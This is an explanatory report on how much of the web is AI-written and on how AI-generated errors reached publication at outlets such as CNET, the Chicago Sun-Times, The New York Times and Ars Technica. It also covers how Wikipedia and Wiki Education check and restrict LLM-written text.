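The gap between Pew's 10% and the 33% for English-only pages is the most puzzling, because both teams used the same archive and the same open detector. Pew published the uncorrected share of flagged pages. If the detector missed pages at the same rate as in Visokay and colleagues' tests, the true figure would be about 13%. Visokay and colleagues left out the 42% of captures with too little text. If none of those contained AI text, their 33% would fall to about 19% of all English captures. The remaining gap between 13% and 19% may come from the cut-off score, which the two teams set differently, and from menus and footers, which Visokay and colleagues removed before scoring. Pew also checked 62,370 pages with Pangram's commercial model, which agreed with the open detector 96% of the time. Because most pages are human-written, two detectors would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa,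 which allows for this, was only 0.61 out of 1.

These estimates are also not fully independent. All of them rely at least partly on Pangram, which gave research credits to two of the teams and employs two of Russell's co-authors. The rise since 2022 is not in doubt, because Graphite's two other detectors also show it, but a systematic error in Pangram would affect every row of the table.

A reader probably comes across less AI text than the totals suggest. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them, and estimated that 11.6% of pages in the top group contained AI text, against 27.5% in the bottom group. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .gov and .edu. Graphite reports that AI-written articles largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT results. None of these studies covers short social media posts, because detectors can't judge such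 short text reliably.

The share is lower in newspapers, which have editors. Russell and colleagues ran 186,507 online articles from 1,528 American papers through Pangram, which flagged 9.1% of them, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed. False alarms can explain little of this, since Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022. The share was 1.7% at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Half of the smaller papers had 2.9% or less, so a minority of them account for much of the 9.3%. Some of the use is routine. At Advance Publications, which owns Cleveland.com, Pangram flagged 81% of weather reports. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, each from a different paper, only seven included a disclosure of AI use.

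### The truth-decay test

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about what AI text is doing to the web. They call one of them truth decay, the idea that false statements become more common as AI text spreads. In a survey of about 300 US adults, 75% agreed that they were coming across incorrect information more often. (The published shares for agreeing, neutral and disagreeing add up to 110%, so at least one is a misprint. If it is the first, about 65% agreed.)

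To test whether AI-written web content is less accurate, the researchers took websites from 33 monthly samples between August 2022 and May 2025. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, such as dates and statistics. Fifty paid annotators recruited online then each searched for evidence on the claims from five pages. They marked every claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or subject to conflicting evidence. A month's error rate was the share of its claims marked as refuted.

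If AI text made the web less accurate, months with more of it should have had higher error rates. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the two. The correlation was −0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no link, so months with more AI text had a weak tendency toward lower error rates. The p-value was 0.27, which means that if there were no link, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about a quarter of the time.

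The test was too small to settle the question, though. Fifty annotators each had five pages with at most five claims per page, which allows up to 1,250 judgements. About a fifth of the claims went to more than one annotator, which leaves roughly 1,000 different claims, or 30 a month from about six pages. The annotators took 41 minutes on average, or about 100 seconds per claim if each had 25.

Suppose that 5% of claims on human-written pages are false. In a monthly sample of 30 claims, annotators would typically refute one or two, and chance alone would usually put the measured error rate about 4 percentage points too high or too low. Now suppose that 10% of claims on AI-written pages are false. The AI share rose from almost nothing to about 35% over the period, so the overall error rate would have risen from 5% to 6.75%. That increase of 1.75 points is less than half the typical monthly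 sampling error, and a test like this one would detect it only about one time in ten.

The test would have an 80% chance of a significant result only if at least about 34% of claims on AI-written pages were false, nearly seven times the human rate. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.50 to +0.16, and +0.16 is the correlation expected if 12% of claims on AI-written pages were false. On these assumptions, the test makes a sevenfold difference unlikely but can't rule out a doubling. These calculations overstate the test's precision, because they assume that the annotators are always right and that the claims on a page are independent of one another.

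The test could also miss many hallucinations, the kind of error that people most associate with language models, because it counted only refuted claims as errors. A careful annotator would mark an invention such as the "Parisian Tiger" as lacking enough evidence, so it would not raise the error rate.

Comparing claims on flagged pages with claims on unflagged pages from the same months would have been a more direct test. Dolezal and colleagues did this for other qualities of the text, but for accuracy they report only the monthly correlation. They suggest that factual accuracy may not be a concern at present, which is a stronger conclusion than 1,000 claims can support. They may still be right, because much AI text probably replaced cheap, hurried articles by people, which may have been no more accurate.

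### More alike and more cheerful

The evidence supported two of the six beliefs, one of which was that AI text makes the web's content more alike. The researchers used software to represent each page's meaning as a list of numbers, then compared pages in pairs. A score near 0 means that two pages are unrelated, and 1 means that they match. AI-written pages averaged 0.070, about a third higher than the 0.053 average for other pages, although both scores are close to zero, as expected for random pages. Months with more AI text also had more similar pages (correlation 0.47, p = 0.004).

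The other result was that AI text is more cheerful. A program that classifies the tone of a text gave AI-written pages an average positive score of 0.70, against 0.34 for the rest, and the monthly correlation was 0.56 (p = 0.0003). Both results remain significant after correcting for six tests. Software measured them on every page, without annotators, which may be why the study could detect them. The researchers found no significant evidence that AI text has made pages more padded, more uniform in style or less likely to link to sources.

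Cheerful writing can be biased, for example if a hotel's page mentions the sea view and leaves out the building site next door. But AI text is most common on .com pages, and businesses describe themselves cheerfully with or without AI. Finding out whether the tone comes from the model or from the purpose of the page would require comparing AI-written and human-written pages of the same kind.

Similarity matters because it makes a slant harder to notice. If twenty travel sites use the same model, they may all leave out the same drawback, and a reader who compares them will find that they agree. But similarity scores are a poor measure of opinion. Two articles on opposite sides of rent control would probably score as similar, because they share a subject and most of their vocabulary. The study shows that AI-written pages cover a somewhat narrower range in a more positive tone, but it doesn't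 show which people or views they favour.

### How often people get it wrong

Whether AI text makes the web less accurate also depends on how accurate human writing is. In a study published in 2005, journalism researcher Scott Maier asked people named in stories from 14 American newspapers to check those stories for mistakes. They found at least one error in 61% of local news and feature stories. Some of these errors were matters of judgement, such as a misleading emphasis. In a 2012 comparison, Colin Porlezza, Maier and Stephan Russ-Mohl counted only factual errors and found them in 48% of American stories, 52% of Italian ones and 60% of Swiss ones. Maier also found that newspapers had corrected fewer than 2% of the stories with factual errors.

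More recently, Russell and colleagues checked 100 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled human-written and 100 that it had labelled AI-generated. They found false or invented claims in 5 of the human-written articles and 41 of the AI-generated ones. One article labelled AI-generated, in the *LA Sentinel*, said that 52% of American women were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the figure is 19%. Another, in the *Advocate-Messenger*, was about that newspaper's history and said that it prints five days a week, when it prints twice a week.

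The 5% can't be compared directly with Maier's rate, which is about ten times higher, because Maier relied on people in the stories. They know how to spell their own names and what they told the reporter, while an outside checker can find only errors that some document contradicts. Such a checker will miss errors in AI-written articles too, so 41% may also be too low. The comparison between flagged and unflagged articles is also weakened because flagged articles come disproportionately from small papers, which may make more mistakes with or without AI. The researchers also don't say whether the checkers knew which articles Pangram had flagged. But the gap is eightfold, so these problems probably explain only part of it.

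This also shows that the truth-decay test would usually have missed even a tenfold difference in error rate between AI and human text. If an article contains 20 checkable claims, 41 flawed articles in 100 correspond to an error rate of about 2.6% per claim, and 5 in 100 to about 0.3%. At those rates, 30 claims a month would have produced about one refuted claim every three months by the end of the study, and hardly any at the start.

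*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, is the largest check of unedited AI answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. 31% had significant problems with sources, such as a missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy, such as an invented detail or outdated information. Russell and colleagues cite the same study for accuracy issues in around 55% of answers, which presumably includes minor ones. The broadcasters have a stake in how AI companies treat their journalism. The assistants date from mid-2025, so current ones may well do better.

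The difference between 20% and 41% doesn't show that newsrooms make AI text worse. A newspaper article is usually longer than a chatbot's answer and contains more claims that could be false, and Russell and colleagues counted errors that the broadcasters might have considered minor. But newspapers published those 41 articles under their own names, so either nobody checked them first or the check missed the errors.

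## Errors that got past editors, from CNET in 2023 to the newspapers of 2026

Some publishers have people read AI text before it goes online, but errors still get through. The earliest well-documented case is CNET, an American technology news site. In November 2022 its personal finance team began testing an AI tool reportedly developed by its owner, the marketing company Red Ventures. Editors wrote an outline, the tool wrote a draft, and the editors expanded and edited it. By January they had published 77 short explainers this way, about 1% of CNET's output in that period. The byline was "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to hover over it to learn that AI was involved, according to The Desk's *CNET rolls back AI-created articles over errors*.

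Gael Breton, a search specialist, noticed the articles in mid-January 2023, according to The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content* (2023). Connie Guglielmo, CNET's editor-in-chief, replied that an editor with subject expertise had reviewed and fact-checked each one before publication. The magazine *Futurism* then read "What Is Compound Interest?", an article Guglielmo had highlighted, and published its findings as *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023), now in the AI Incident Database.

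### The compound-interest article

CNET told its readers that if they put $10,000 into a savings account at 3% interest, compounding once a year, they would "earn" $10,300 in the first year. The article introduced a formula as the way to calculate compound interest, but the formula gives the balance in the account. In standard notation it is

balance = deposit × (1 + r/n)^(n × t)

where r is the yearly rate, n is the number of times a year that the bank adds interest, and t is the number of years. Here r is 0.03 and both n and t are 1, so the balance is $10,000 × 1.03 = $10,300. The saver already had $10,000 of that and earns $300.

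An editor who redid the multiplication would also have got $10,300, and might well have moved on. The only mistake is the word "earn". To catch the error, the editor had to ask whether the answer made sense, since earning $10,300 on a $10,000 deposit is a return of 103%.

Editors needed some knowledge of lending to catch an error about car loans. According to the article, a borrower who takes out $25,000 at 4% pays a flat $1,000 in interest each year. But borrowers usually pay interest only on what they still owe, which shrinks with every payment. On a five-year loan with equal monthly payments of about $460, the interest is about $916 in the first year and $118 in the last. The total is roughly $2,625, a little over half of the $5,000 implied by CNET's explanation.

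CNET also told readers that a one-year certificate of deposit, a savings product that locks money away for a fixed time, compounds only once. *Futurism* found one from Chase that compounds daily and one from Capital One that compounds monthly. CNET's staff then found another mistake themselves, a confusion of APR, an interest rate that ignores compounding, with APY, which includes it. Their correction was more than 160 words long. It appeared on 16 January, four days after the article, according to InsideHook's *CNET's AI-Assisted Articles Are Making Big Mistakes*.

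*Futurism* guessed that CNET's editors had lost focus, like safety drivers in self-driving cars who have nothing to do. Few finance articles are easier to check than this one, and many people who have paid off a car loan would recognise its mistakes.

### What the audit found, and what it cost

CNET's finance team then audited all 77 articles and corrected 41 of them, or 53%. *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI stories* (Roush, 2023) attributes the number of corrections to reporting by The Verge. Guglielmo wrote only that a "small number" needed substantial correction, and that several others had minor problems such as incomplete company names, transposed numbers and vague language. She gave neither a total nor a breakdown, according to CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*, so nobody outside CNET can say how many of the 41 were serious.

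CNET also corrected a handful of articles by replacing phrases that closely resembled other publishers' wording. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* mentions a piece on overdraft fees with nearly the same phrasing as an earlier one from Forbes Advisor. In *News Site Admits AI Journalist Plagiarized and Made Stuff Up*, Christian quotes Guglielmo's explanation that either the editor had not used CNET's plagiarism checker properly or the checker had failed to catch the passages.

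CNET did not publish its audit method, but the corrections give some idea of it. A company name with a word missing reads normally, and so does a rate of 4.53% that should be 4.35%. People find such mistakes by comparing the article with the company's own page, and they find copied sentences by comparing it with other articles. The first edit had been meant to improve a draft, but by the time of the audit the team knew that the tool made mistakes and that outsiders were looking for more.

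The 53% correction rate doesn't measure how well the editors did, because nobody recorded how many errors they removed before publication. If they had fixed nine of ten errors in every draft, they would have caught 90% of the errors, and all 77 articles would still have needed a correction. The figure also doesn't show that the tool did worse than reporters, whose stories had factual errors about as often in Maier's surveys. But newspaper reporters depend on interviews and work to deadlines, while CNET had weeks to get its explanations of savings accounts right.

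CNET paused the tool. In June 2023 it adopted a policy that no story would come entirely from an AI tool, though The Decoder notes that it was still exploring AI for outlines and explanatory text. The errors did not affect the articles' Google rankings. They did more damage on Wikipedia, where volunteer editors rate the reliability of publications. The editors had placed CNET in their top category until 2020, then moved it to "no consensus" after Red Ventures bought it. Because of the AI articles, they rated it "generally unreliable" from November 2022. TechSpot's *CNET's AI-generated news experiment leads to Wikipedia downgrading its reliability rating* says that rating continued into 2024, whereas Slashdot's *AI-Generated Articles Prompt Wikipedia To Downgrade CNET's Reliability Rating*, quoting the technology site Ars Technica, says it covered only the three months of the experiment. One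 of the Wikipedia editors, in a comment that Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024) reproduces, complained that CNET had claimed people vetted everything and had issued corrections only after getting caught.

Red Ventures agreed to sell CNET for $100 million in 2024. It had paid $500 million in 2020, according to TheWrap's *Ziff Davis to Buy CNET for $100 Million*, though The Desk reports that this price also covered other sites. Online media companies generally lost value over those years, so CNET's 77 AI-written articles probably explain little of the drop in its price.

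### A reading list that nobody read

Later cases differ widely in what happened to the human review. Most of those below appear in *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of mistakes and scandals in the British trade publication Press Gazette.

On Sunday 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* carried a 64-page summer guide, "Heat Index", that recommended 15 books. Only five were real, according to WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*. The list credited Isabel Allende with a family saga about rising sea levels and Andy Weir, who wrote *The Martian*, with a thriller about a secretly conscious AI system. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* quotes the blurbs, which are good imitations. Allende's, for example, mixes magical realism with long-buried family secrets. A reader who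 knows these authors would find nothing odd in the blurbs, but might notice that the books were unfamiliar.

The newspaper had bought the guide from King Features, a Hearst company that supplies comics and columns. King Features got it from a freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, who used AI for the list and did not check the result. Victor Lim, an executive at the newspaper's owner, told 404 Media (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*) that nobody at the newspaper had reviewed the section. Staff never reviewed King Features' inserts because they assumed that a newspaper publisher would already have edited them. The circulation department had made the deal to save money. King Features strictly banned AI-written content, and Buscaglia had not disclosed that he used AI.

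Even searching for just two of the 15 titles, picked at random, would have turned up at least one fake nine times out of ten, and searching for three would have done so 98% of the time. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* ran the same list a few days before the *Sun-Times* did.

A book blogger known as Tina TBR posted a photo of the page on Instagram on Monday evening. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* gives a nearly minute-by-minute timeline of what followed. One of her followers reposted the photo on Bluesky at 6:04 on Tuesday morning, and at 8:44 an executive emailed Melissa Bell, who runs the newspaper's parent organisation. Bell thought the photo was an AI-generated joke. The first public statement went out at 9:19. Nine days later the newspaper's staff reported further errors in the guide, and Bell published a long apology, which had to be corrected because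 she had misstated which comics the paper buys. The *Sun-Times* now requires its standards team and newsroom editors to review licensed material before it runs.

### Checks that the rules required

Politiken, a Danish daily, has a tool that drafts fact boxes from its own archive, and its rules require a person to check and approve the result. In May 2025 it published a box about an author with wrong information about his prizes and books. The editor-in-chief, Amalie Kestler, told the Danish trade magazine *Journalisten* that somebody had used an open AI tool instead of the archive tool and that nobody had verified the text. In its published correction, however, Politiken connected the errors with tests of the archive-based tools and described the human control as not "carried out properly". In either case, a quick check of the author's bibliography would have caught the mistakes.

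A year later, a journalist at Berlingske, another Danish newspaper, wanted an AI tool to summarise what experts had told the paper in an earlier article, but the article was never included. The tool produced a summary with invented experts and quotations. Berlingske removed seven paragraphs, corrected two other quotations and suspended the journalist. Its rules ban AI for writing articles and require a journalist to work through whatever an AI tool returns. Tom Jensen, the editor-in-chief, said that the journalist had clearly followed neither rule. The earlier article was in Berlingske's archive, so comparing the summary with it would have taken a few minutes and shown that the experts were not in it.

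*Wired*, an American technology magazine, normally gives a first-time contributor's story a fact-check and a second edit by a senior editor. By its own account, it did neither properly for a story it published in May 2025 under the name "Margaux Blanchard". It took the story down after receiving an unusual request for payment, and later concluded that AI had fabricated it.

Some publishers rely on a ban on AI instead of a check. In December 2026 the news outlet *Washington Sun*, which prohibits AI in the writing and editing of its stories, said it had found several recent stories that broke the rule. It removed some and rewrote others, according to Editor & Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI*. King Features and Berlingske also had bans. A ban may reduce the amount of AI text that reaches editors, but it also gives them a reason to assume that a colleague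 wrote whatever they receive, and to expect the kinds of mistakes a colleague would make.

### Edited, and still wrong

In April 2026 *The New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative opposition, as calling members of parliament who switch parties "turncoats" and demanding that they resign that night and stand in a by-election the next day. Poilievre had not said this. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation from a speech in March. He actually said, in a speech in April, that voters should be able to petition to remove such members.

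The invented quotation is close enough to his position that an editor who followed Canadian politics could have approved it without checking. But it replaces his policy, a petition that voters may start, with an immediate resignation, and it adds an insult. The *Times* corrected the article on 1 May, more than two weeks after publication. Its note says the reporter should have checked what the tool returned, and does not mention the editors. Articles at the *Times* normally go through an edit, and nothing suggests that this one skipped it, so most likely editors read the sentence and nobody checked it against the speech.

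More is known about how a similar error happened at Ars Technica. Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, who had covered CNET's downgrade on Wikipedia two years earlier, was adding material from a blog post by Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer, to an existing draft. Edwards tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract passages word for word, but its content rules blocked the post, which described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and somewhere in this process a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words ended up in his notes as quotations. Edwards was working while ill and did not check his notes against the post before using them.

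ChatGPT had Shambaugh's actual words in its prompt, but a model that has the source can still reword it, and quotation marks make the result look like an exact copy. OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) adds that the article had a co-author, so at least one other person had a stake in it. Ars Technica retracted the article, apologised to Shambaugh and fired Edwards. Its new rules forbid reporters to use AI to extract or summarise anything that they then attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase.

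Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, describes a more deliberate experiment. The Daily Beast, an American news site, used AI to write "cheats", its 150-word summaries of news stories. An error got through despite the site's guardrails. A summary should be among the easiest texts to check, because it can be compared with the original story.

### An author without an editor

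Peter Vandermeersch had been editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC and chief executive of the Irish arm of Mediahuis, the group that owns it. In October 2025 he started a newsletter about journalism. Menno van den Bos, a journalist writing for NRC, later found that 15 of 53 posts contained quotations he could not verify.

In one post, Vandermeersch had quoted eight people from a special issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review*, but none of them appears in it. One of the eight wrote CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). She didn't remember saying the words he attributed to her, and she searched for them without success. Although she was the person best placed to know, she still couldn't quite prove that the quotation was false.

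In *I am admitting my mistake* (2026), Vandermeersch wrote that he had used AI tools to summarise reports and then worked from the summaries. He said he should have presented the quotations as paraphrases. The CJR article rejects this because there was nothing to paraphrase. He also admitted that he had known for some months that some quotations were wrong and had left them up. He had long recommended "human oversight" to colleagues, but only he saw the posts before publication, and he had already decided to trust the summaries.

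### What each check covered

The table sets the main cases side by side. A dash marks something that Tobitt does not give.

| Publisher | Error | Check before publication | Who found it | Time until correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNET, January 2023 | $10,300 "earned" on $10,000, and other finance errors | Editing, and a fact-check according to CNET | *Futurism* | Four days for this article, up to two months or more for others |
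| *Chicago Sun-Times*, May 2025 | Ten of 15 recommended books not real | None at the newspaper | A book blogger | Two days |
| Politiken, May 2025 | Wrong prizes and books in a fact box | Required, but not properly done | – | – |
| Vandermeersch, from October 2025 | Unverifiable quotations in 15 of 53 posts | None by anyone else | Van den Bos, for NRC | Up to five months |
| Ars Technica, early 2026 | Invented quotations from Shambaugh | Probably normal editing, but no comparison with the blog post | – | – |
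| *The New York Times*, April 2026 | Invented quotation from Poilievre | Probably normal editing, but no comparison with the speech | – | More than two weeks |
| Berlingske, May 2026 | Invented experts and quotations | Required, but not done by the journalist | – | – |

In every case where the finder is known, including the smaller ones on Tobitt's list, someone outside the publication found the problem. Thomas Heerma van Voss, a Dutch novelist, saw that *Harper's Bazaar* had got the plot of his book wrong. When he asked ChatGPT what the book was about, it gave much the same answer. A reader noticed that a book review in *The New York Times* resembled an earlier one in *The Guardian*, and the reviewer admitted that an AI tool had put the *Guardian*'s material into his draft.

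### Mistakes that reading does not reveal

Some mistakes are so obvious that no one can have read the final version carefully before it went online. In May 2026 the *Telegraph* left a chatbot's offer of two more subheadings in the middle of a story about Donald Trump's visit to China. *Marie Claire Australia* left in a chatbot's remark that its new version felt "more magazine-style".

A quotation, a book title or a figure can be wrong without leaving any such trace. The false Poilievre quotation is fluent, it suits the speaker, and it supports the point that the article was making. Careful reading may even help it through, since an editor who reads for sense and consistency will find both. The editor has to leave the draft and look at something else:

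- For a quotation from a speech or a web page, searching the source for a few consecutive words is enough. Shambaugh's post and Poilievre's speech would each have returned nothing.
- For a book, a publisher's or library's catalogue will do, and for a prize the list of winners.
- For a figure, the editor needs the page it came from, and then has to check that it measures what the sentence claims. CNET's $10,300 was the right number for the wrong quantity.

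A simple program could do the search for quotations, and some Norwegian newsrooms have software compare every AI text with its source before a person reads it. Quotations from interviews are harder to check, because the only source may be a recording or the reporter's notes. If an AI tool wrote the notes, as happened to Edwards, comparing the article with them doesn't show that the quotations are accurate.

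At Ars Technica, Berlingske and *The New York Times*, and in Vandermeersch's newsletter, the errors began when someone used AI to summarise or extract, which many newsrooms regard as the safe use. A person then wrote at least part of the article around the result. A newsroom rule that sends "AI-written articles" to a special check would have missed most of these errors, and an AI-text detector would probably have classified all but a sentence or two as human writing.

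Checking material against its source also has limits. Since early 2026, publications including *Forbes*, *Vice* and *Glamour* have quoted a "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, more than 30 times between them. A service that connects journalists with experts removed her profile after finding the details false. A reporter who compared the printed quotation with the original email would have found a perfect match, but also needed to check whether Dr Nicolaou existed and had a practice. Similarly, several British newspapers ran an AI-altered image of Thai policemen undercover in drag. The image came from a police station's own Facebook page.

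An article can carry a reporter's byline even if that reporter has never read it. In September 2026 Cleveland.com, whose AI desk has reporters verify its drafts, published a story under the name of Kaitlin Durbin, who was on her honeymoon and had neither written nor reviewed it. The site said the byline was an error and changed it to "Express Desk".

### Why no failure rate follows

These cases don't show how often review fails, because their number depends on how many people are looking for mistakes and which ones they can recognise. Tobitt's list had 30 entries in September 2026, with two from 2023, none from 2024, ten from 2025 and 18 from the first nine months of 2026. Newsrooms still made mistakes in 2024. One of the suspicious articles that publishers removed in 2025 had appeared in 2024, and nobody had noticed.

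Those are mostly mistakes that a victim or an expert could recognize. Shambaugh knew what he had written, and book bloggers know which novels exist, but a wrong founding date in a small newspaper's article about a hardware shop has no such reader to notice it.

CNET's 41 of 77 and Vandermeersch's 15 of 53 are better numbers because each audit covered the whole set. But both audits began after an outsider or a colleague had found something wrong, so a publisher picked at random would probably have a lower error rate. Experiments with planted errors give a better idea of how many errors reviewers catch.

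Successful checks are even harder to count, since an editor who deletes a false quotation has no reason to announce it. *The Grind*, a small Toronto magazine, is an exception. In June 2025 its editors became suspicious of a writer who lived outside Canada but had described two local restaurants in detail. The writer then admitted that the people and places were "fictional composites". The editors checked the other articles they had commissioned for the issue, asked for sources, and received fake phone numbers and broken links. They strongly suspected that AI had written seven more pieces. The public knows about this only because the magazine came out late and the editors explained why.

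## Wikipedia, which checks AI text by hand, and Grokipedia, which does not

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and most changes appear immediately, so volunteers usually check text after it is published. They rely mainly on a rule called verifiability, under which anyone who adds a claim should cite a published source that supports it. If the source doesn't support it, any editor may delete the claim, even if it is true. Volunteers can apply the rule to subjects they know little about, because they only have to compare a claim with its source.

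### The 178 flagged articles

Wiki Education, which brings university classes into editing Wikipedia, accounts for about 19% of new active editors on the English site. Its *Reflecting on the Fall 2025 term for the Wikipedia Student Program* (2026) reports that 6,410 students added 5.03 million words to 6,250 articles that term. After ChatGPT appeared, staff spot-checked new editors' citations, mainly to make sure the sources existed. In the first half of 2025, they found more and more text with signs of AI writing, such as bold words in odd places.

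In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education reports running all 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, the detector that most of the web-wide estimates rely on. Pangram flagged 178, none of them from before ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month comparing the flagged articles with their sources.

The staff expected to find invented references, but only 7% of the flagged articles, about a dozen, had any. More than two-thirds, roughly 120 articles, failed verification, meaning that the sources were real and relevant but did not contain the claims. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence. The staff could tell that the cited pages didn't support these claims, but not whether the claims were false. They cut some articles down to a few sentences, moved recent ones back to the authors' drafts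 and proposed others for deletion. Other Wikipedia editors then reversed several of the proposed deletions.

The staff did not check a matched set of articles that Pangram had passed. People also cite sources carelessly, so the study can't show how much worse the flagged articles were, or how many bad ones the detector missed. If only 5% of the 2,900 articles Pangram passed would have failed the same check, that is 145 articles, more than the staff found among the flagged ones. There are probably few articles that people wrote from their sources in which nearly every sentence fails, so the flag probably picks out the worst cases. But checking a random sample of 100 unflagged articles would have settled the question, and would have taken the same staff a little over two weeks at the same pace.

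### Flag, remove, ask the author

In the autumn 2025 term, Wiki Education began running participants' edits through Pangram almost in real time. The checks include sandboxes, the practice pages where students draft their work, so staff can often step in before the text reaches an article. Of 1,406 alerts in the second half of 2025, only 314 concerned live articles. Flagged participants get an automatic email, and some have then removed the text themselves.

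If the text is already in an article, the staff take it out. They then ask the person who added it to quote the source paragraph that each claim summarises. Text that passes may go back, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A false alarm therefore causes fairly little extra work, since a student who worked from the sources can find the paragraphs quickly. Some instructors doubted the detector until they tried to verify their students' text themselves.

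In autumn 2025, 5% of participants had flagged text in a live article. Wiki Education had expected about 25%, based on extending the earlier trend, but it had no comparison group, and some students might have become warier of chatbots without any emails. A team from Princeton University, the University of Mississippi and Wiki Education itself has since measured the share of the student programme's contributions that Pangram flags. According to Wiki Education, that share peaked in spring 2025 and has fallen to just above 10%. It is higher than the 5% because most flagged text never leaves the sandboxes.

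The flagged share would also fall if students got better at disguising AI text. The team ran student edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's release through Pangram, which rated all of them human-written, so false alarms on ordinary prose seem to be rare. Pangram was less reliable on bibliographies and outlines. The team couldn't test how much AI text Pangram misses in the same way, because nobody knows which recent edits a model wrote. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on tasks that Wikipedia editors might give a model, such as writing the opening paragraph of a section, summarising an article or making a sentence more neutral. Detectors trained on labelled examples averaged 78% accuracy, and those that need no examples averaged 58%. Text generated for these tasks is closer to human writing than a whole article generated from a one-line prompt. The 10% is therefore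 best treated as a minimum, at least for students who use a model for a sentence or two at a time.

Wiki Education now also teaches students to check claims against their cited sources. Students take a passage that Pangram flagged in a past participant's work, read the cited source and try to find the claim.

### What English Wikipedia allows

Volunteers have gradually tightened Wikipedia's general rules on AI text. In August 2025 they allowed the fast deletion of articles that a model had obviously written with minimal human input, according to The Wikipedian's *The Top Ten Wikipedia Stories of 2025*. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects* quotes a volunteer reviewer who complained, in the discussion beforehand, of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". That November they adopted a short guideline against using LLMs to write new articles from scratch (quoted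 in Willison, 2025). It did not cover additions to existing articles.

Editors replaced it on 20 March 2026. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 people. One reason, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, was that complaints about AI text were overwhelming the volunteers who handle them. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes its two exceptions:

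- Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing and adopt some of them after reviewing them, as long as the model adds no content of its own. The guideline warns that a model can go further than asked and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the sentence.
- Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia into English, if they know the other language well enough to check the result.

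In both exceptions, the editor can compare the output with an existing text, either their own draft or the original article. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that the guideline tells editors to consider a text's content and not reject it for its style alone, because some people write the way LLMs do. The German-language Wikipedia adopted a similar ban in February 2026, with an exception for machine translation. Nearly two-thirds of participants supported it.

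### Translations with the wrong sources

The translation exception can fail if the translator doesn't make the comparison. The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles and tells them to use LLMs for most of the work. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes a draft about the La Bourdonnaye family, French nobles, that cited a page of a book for the family's origin. Ilyas Lebleu, a volunteer editor, checked the page and found no mention of the family. Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list of the organisation's work and found more errors, including swapped sources and unsourced sentences. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had new paragraphs that cited unrelated material.

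A bilingual reader who compared only the prose might have missed the swapped sources. The translators also had little time. One job was advertised at $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, or about $2.30 an hour at full time, with an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week. A full-time translator would therefore have two to eight hours to translate and format each article and do any checking of sources. Jonathan Zimmermann, the organisation's founder, told 404 Media that there is no fixed quota and that some of the problem cases came from translators who had produced an unusually large amount for the hours they worked.

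Wikipedia's editors still allow the translations, but a translator for the organisation who receives four justified warnings within six months for text that fails verification loses the right to edit if they add more such text. Editors may then delete that person's contributions without checking each one, unless an established editor takes responsibility for them. The organisation now also has a second model compare the finished draft with the original. Zimmermann says that this supplements the translators' own check and that early results are good, but 404 Media gives no figures.

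### Why checking costs more than writing

Wiki Education spent far more time cleaning up the 178 articles than the students had probably spent creating them, and it concluded that its staff could have researched and written the articles in less time. It gives no record of hours, so this is a judgement, but a plausible one. To confirm a sentence, the checker has to get the source, which may be a book, and read until they find the claim. If the claim isn't there, they have to read all the relevant parts to be sure. Someone who writes from the source has already done that reading.

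Wikipedia's volunteers have no budget for the extra work of checking AI text. Wikipedia's page on large language models cites an informal social contract under which editors put enough effort into their contributions that others don't have to clean up after them. Wiki Education's request for quoted paragraphs and the four-warnings rule both shift some of the work back to the person who added the text. Deleting a blocked translator's work unread takes volunteers even less time, but it will also remove some accurate articles.

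### Musk's case against Wikipedia

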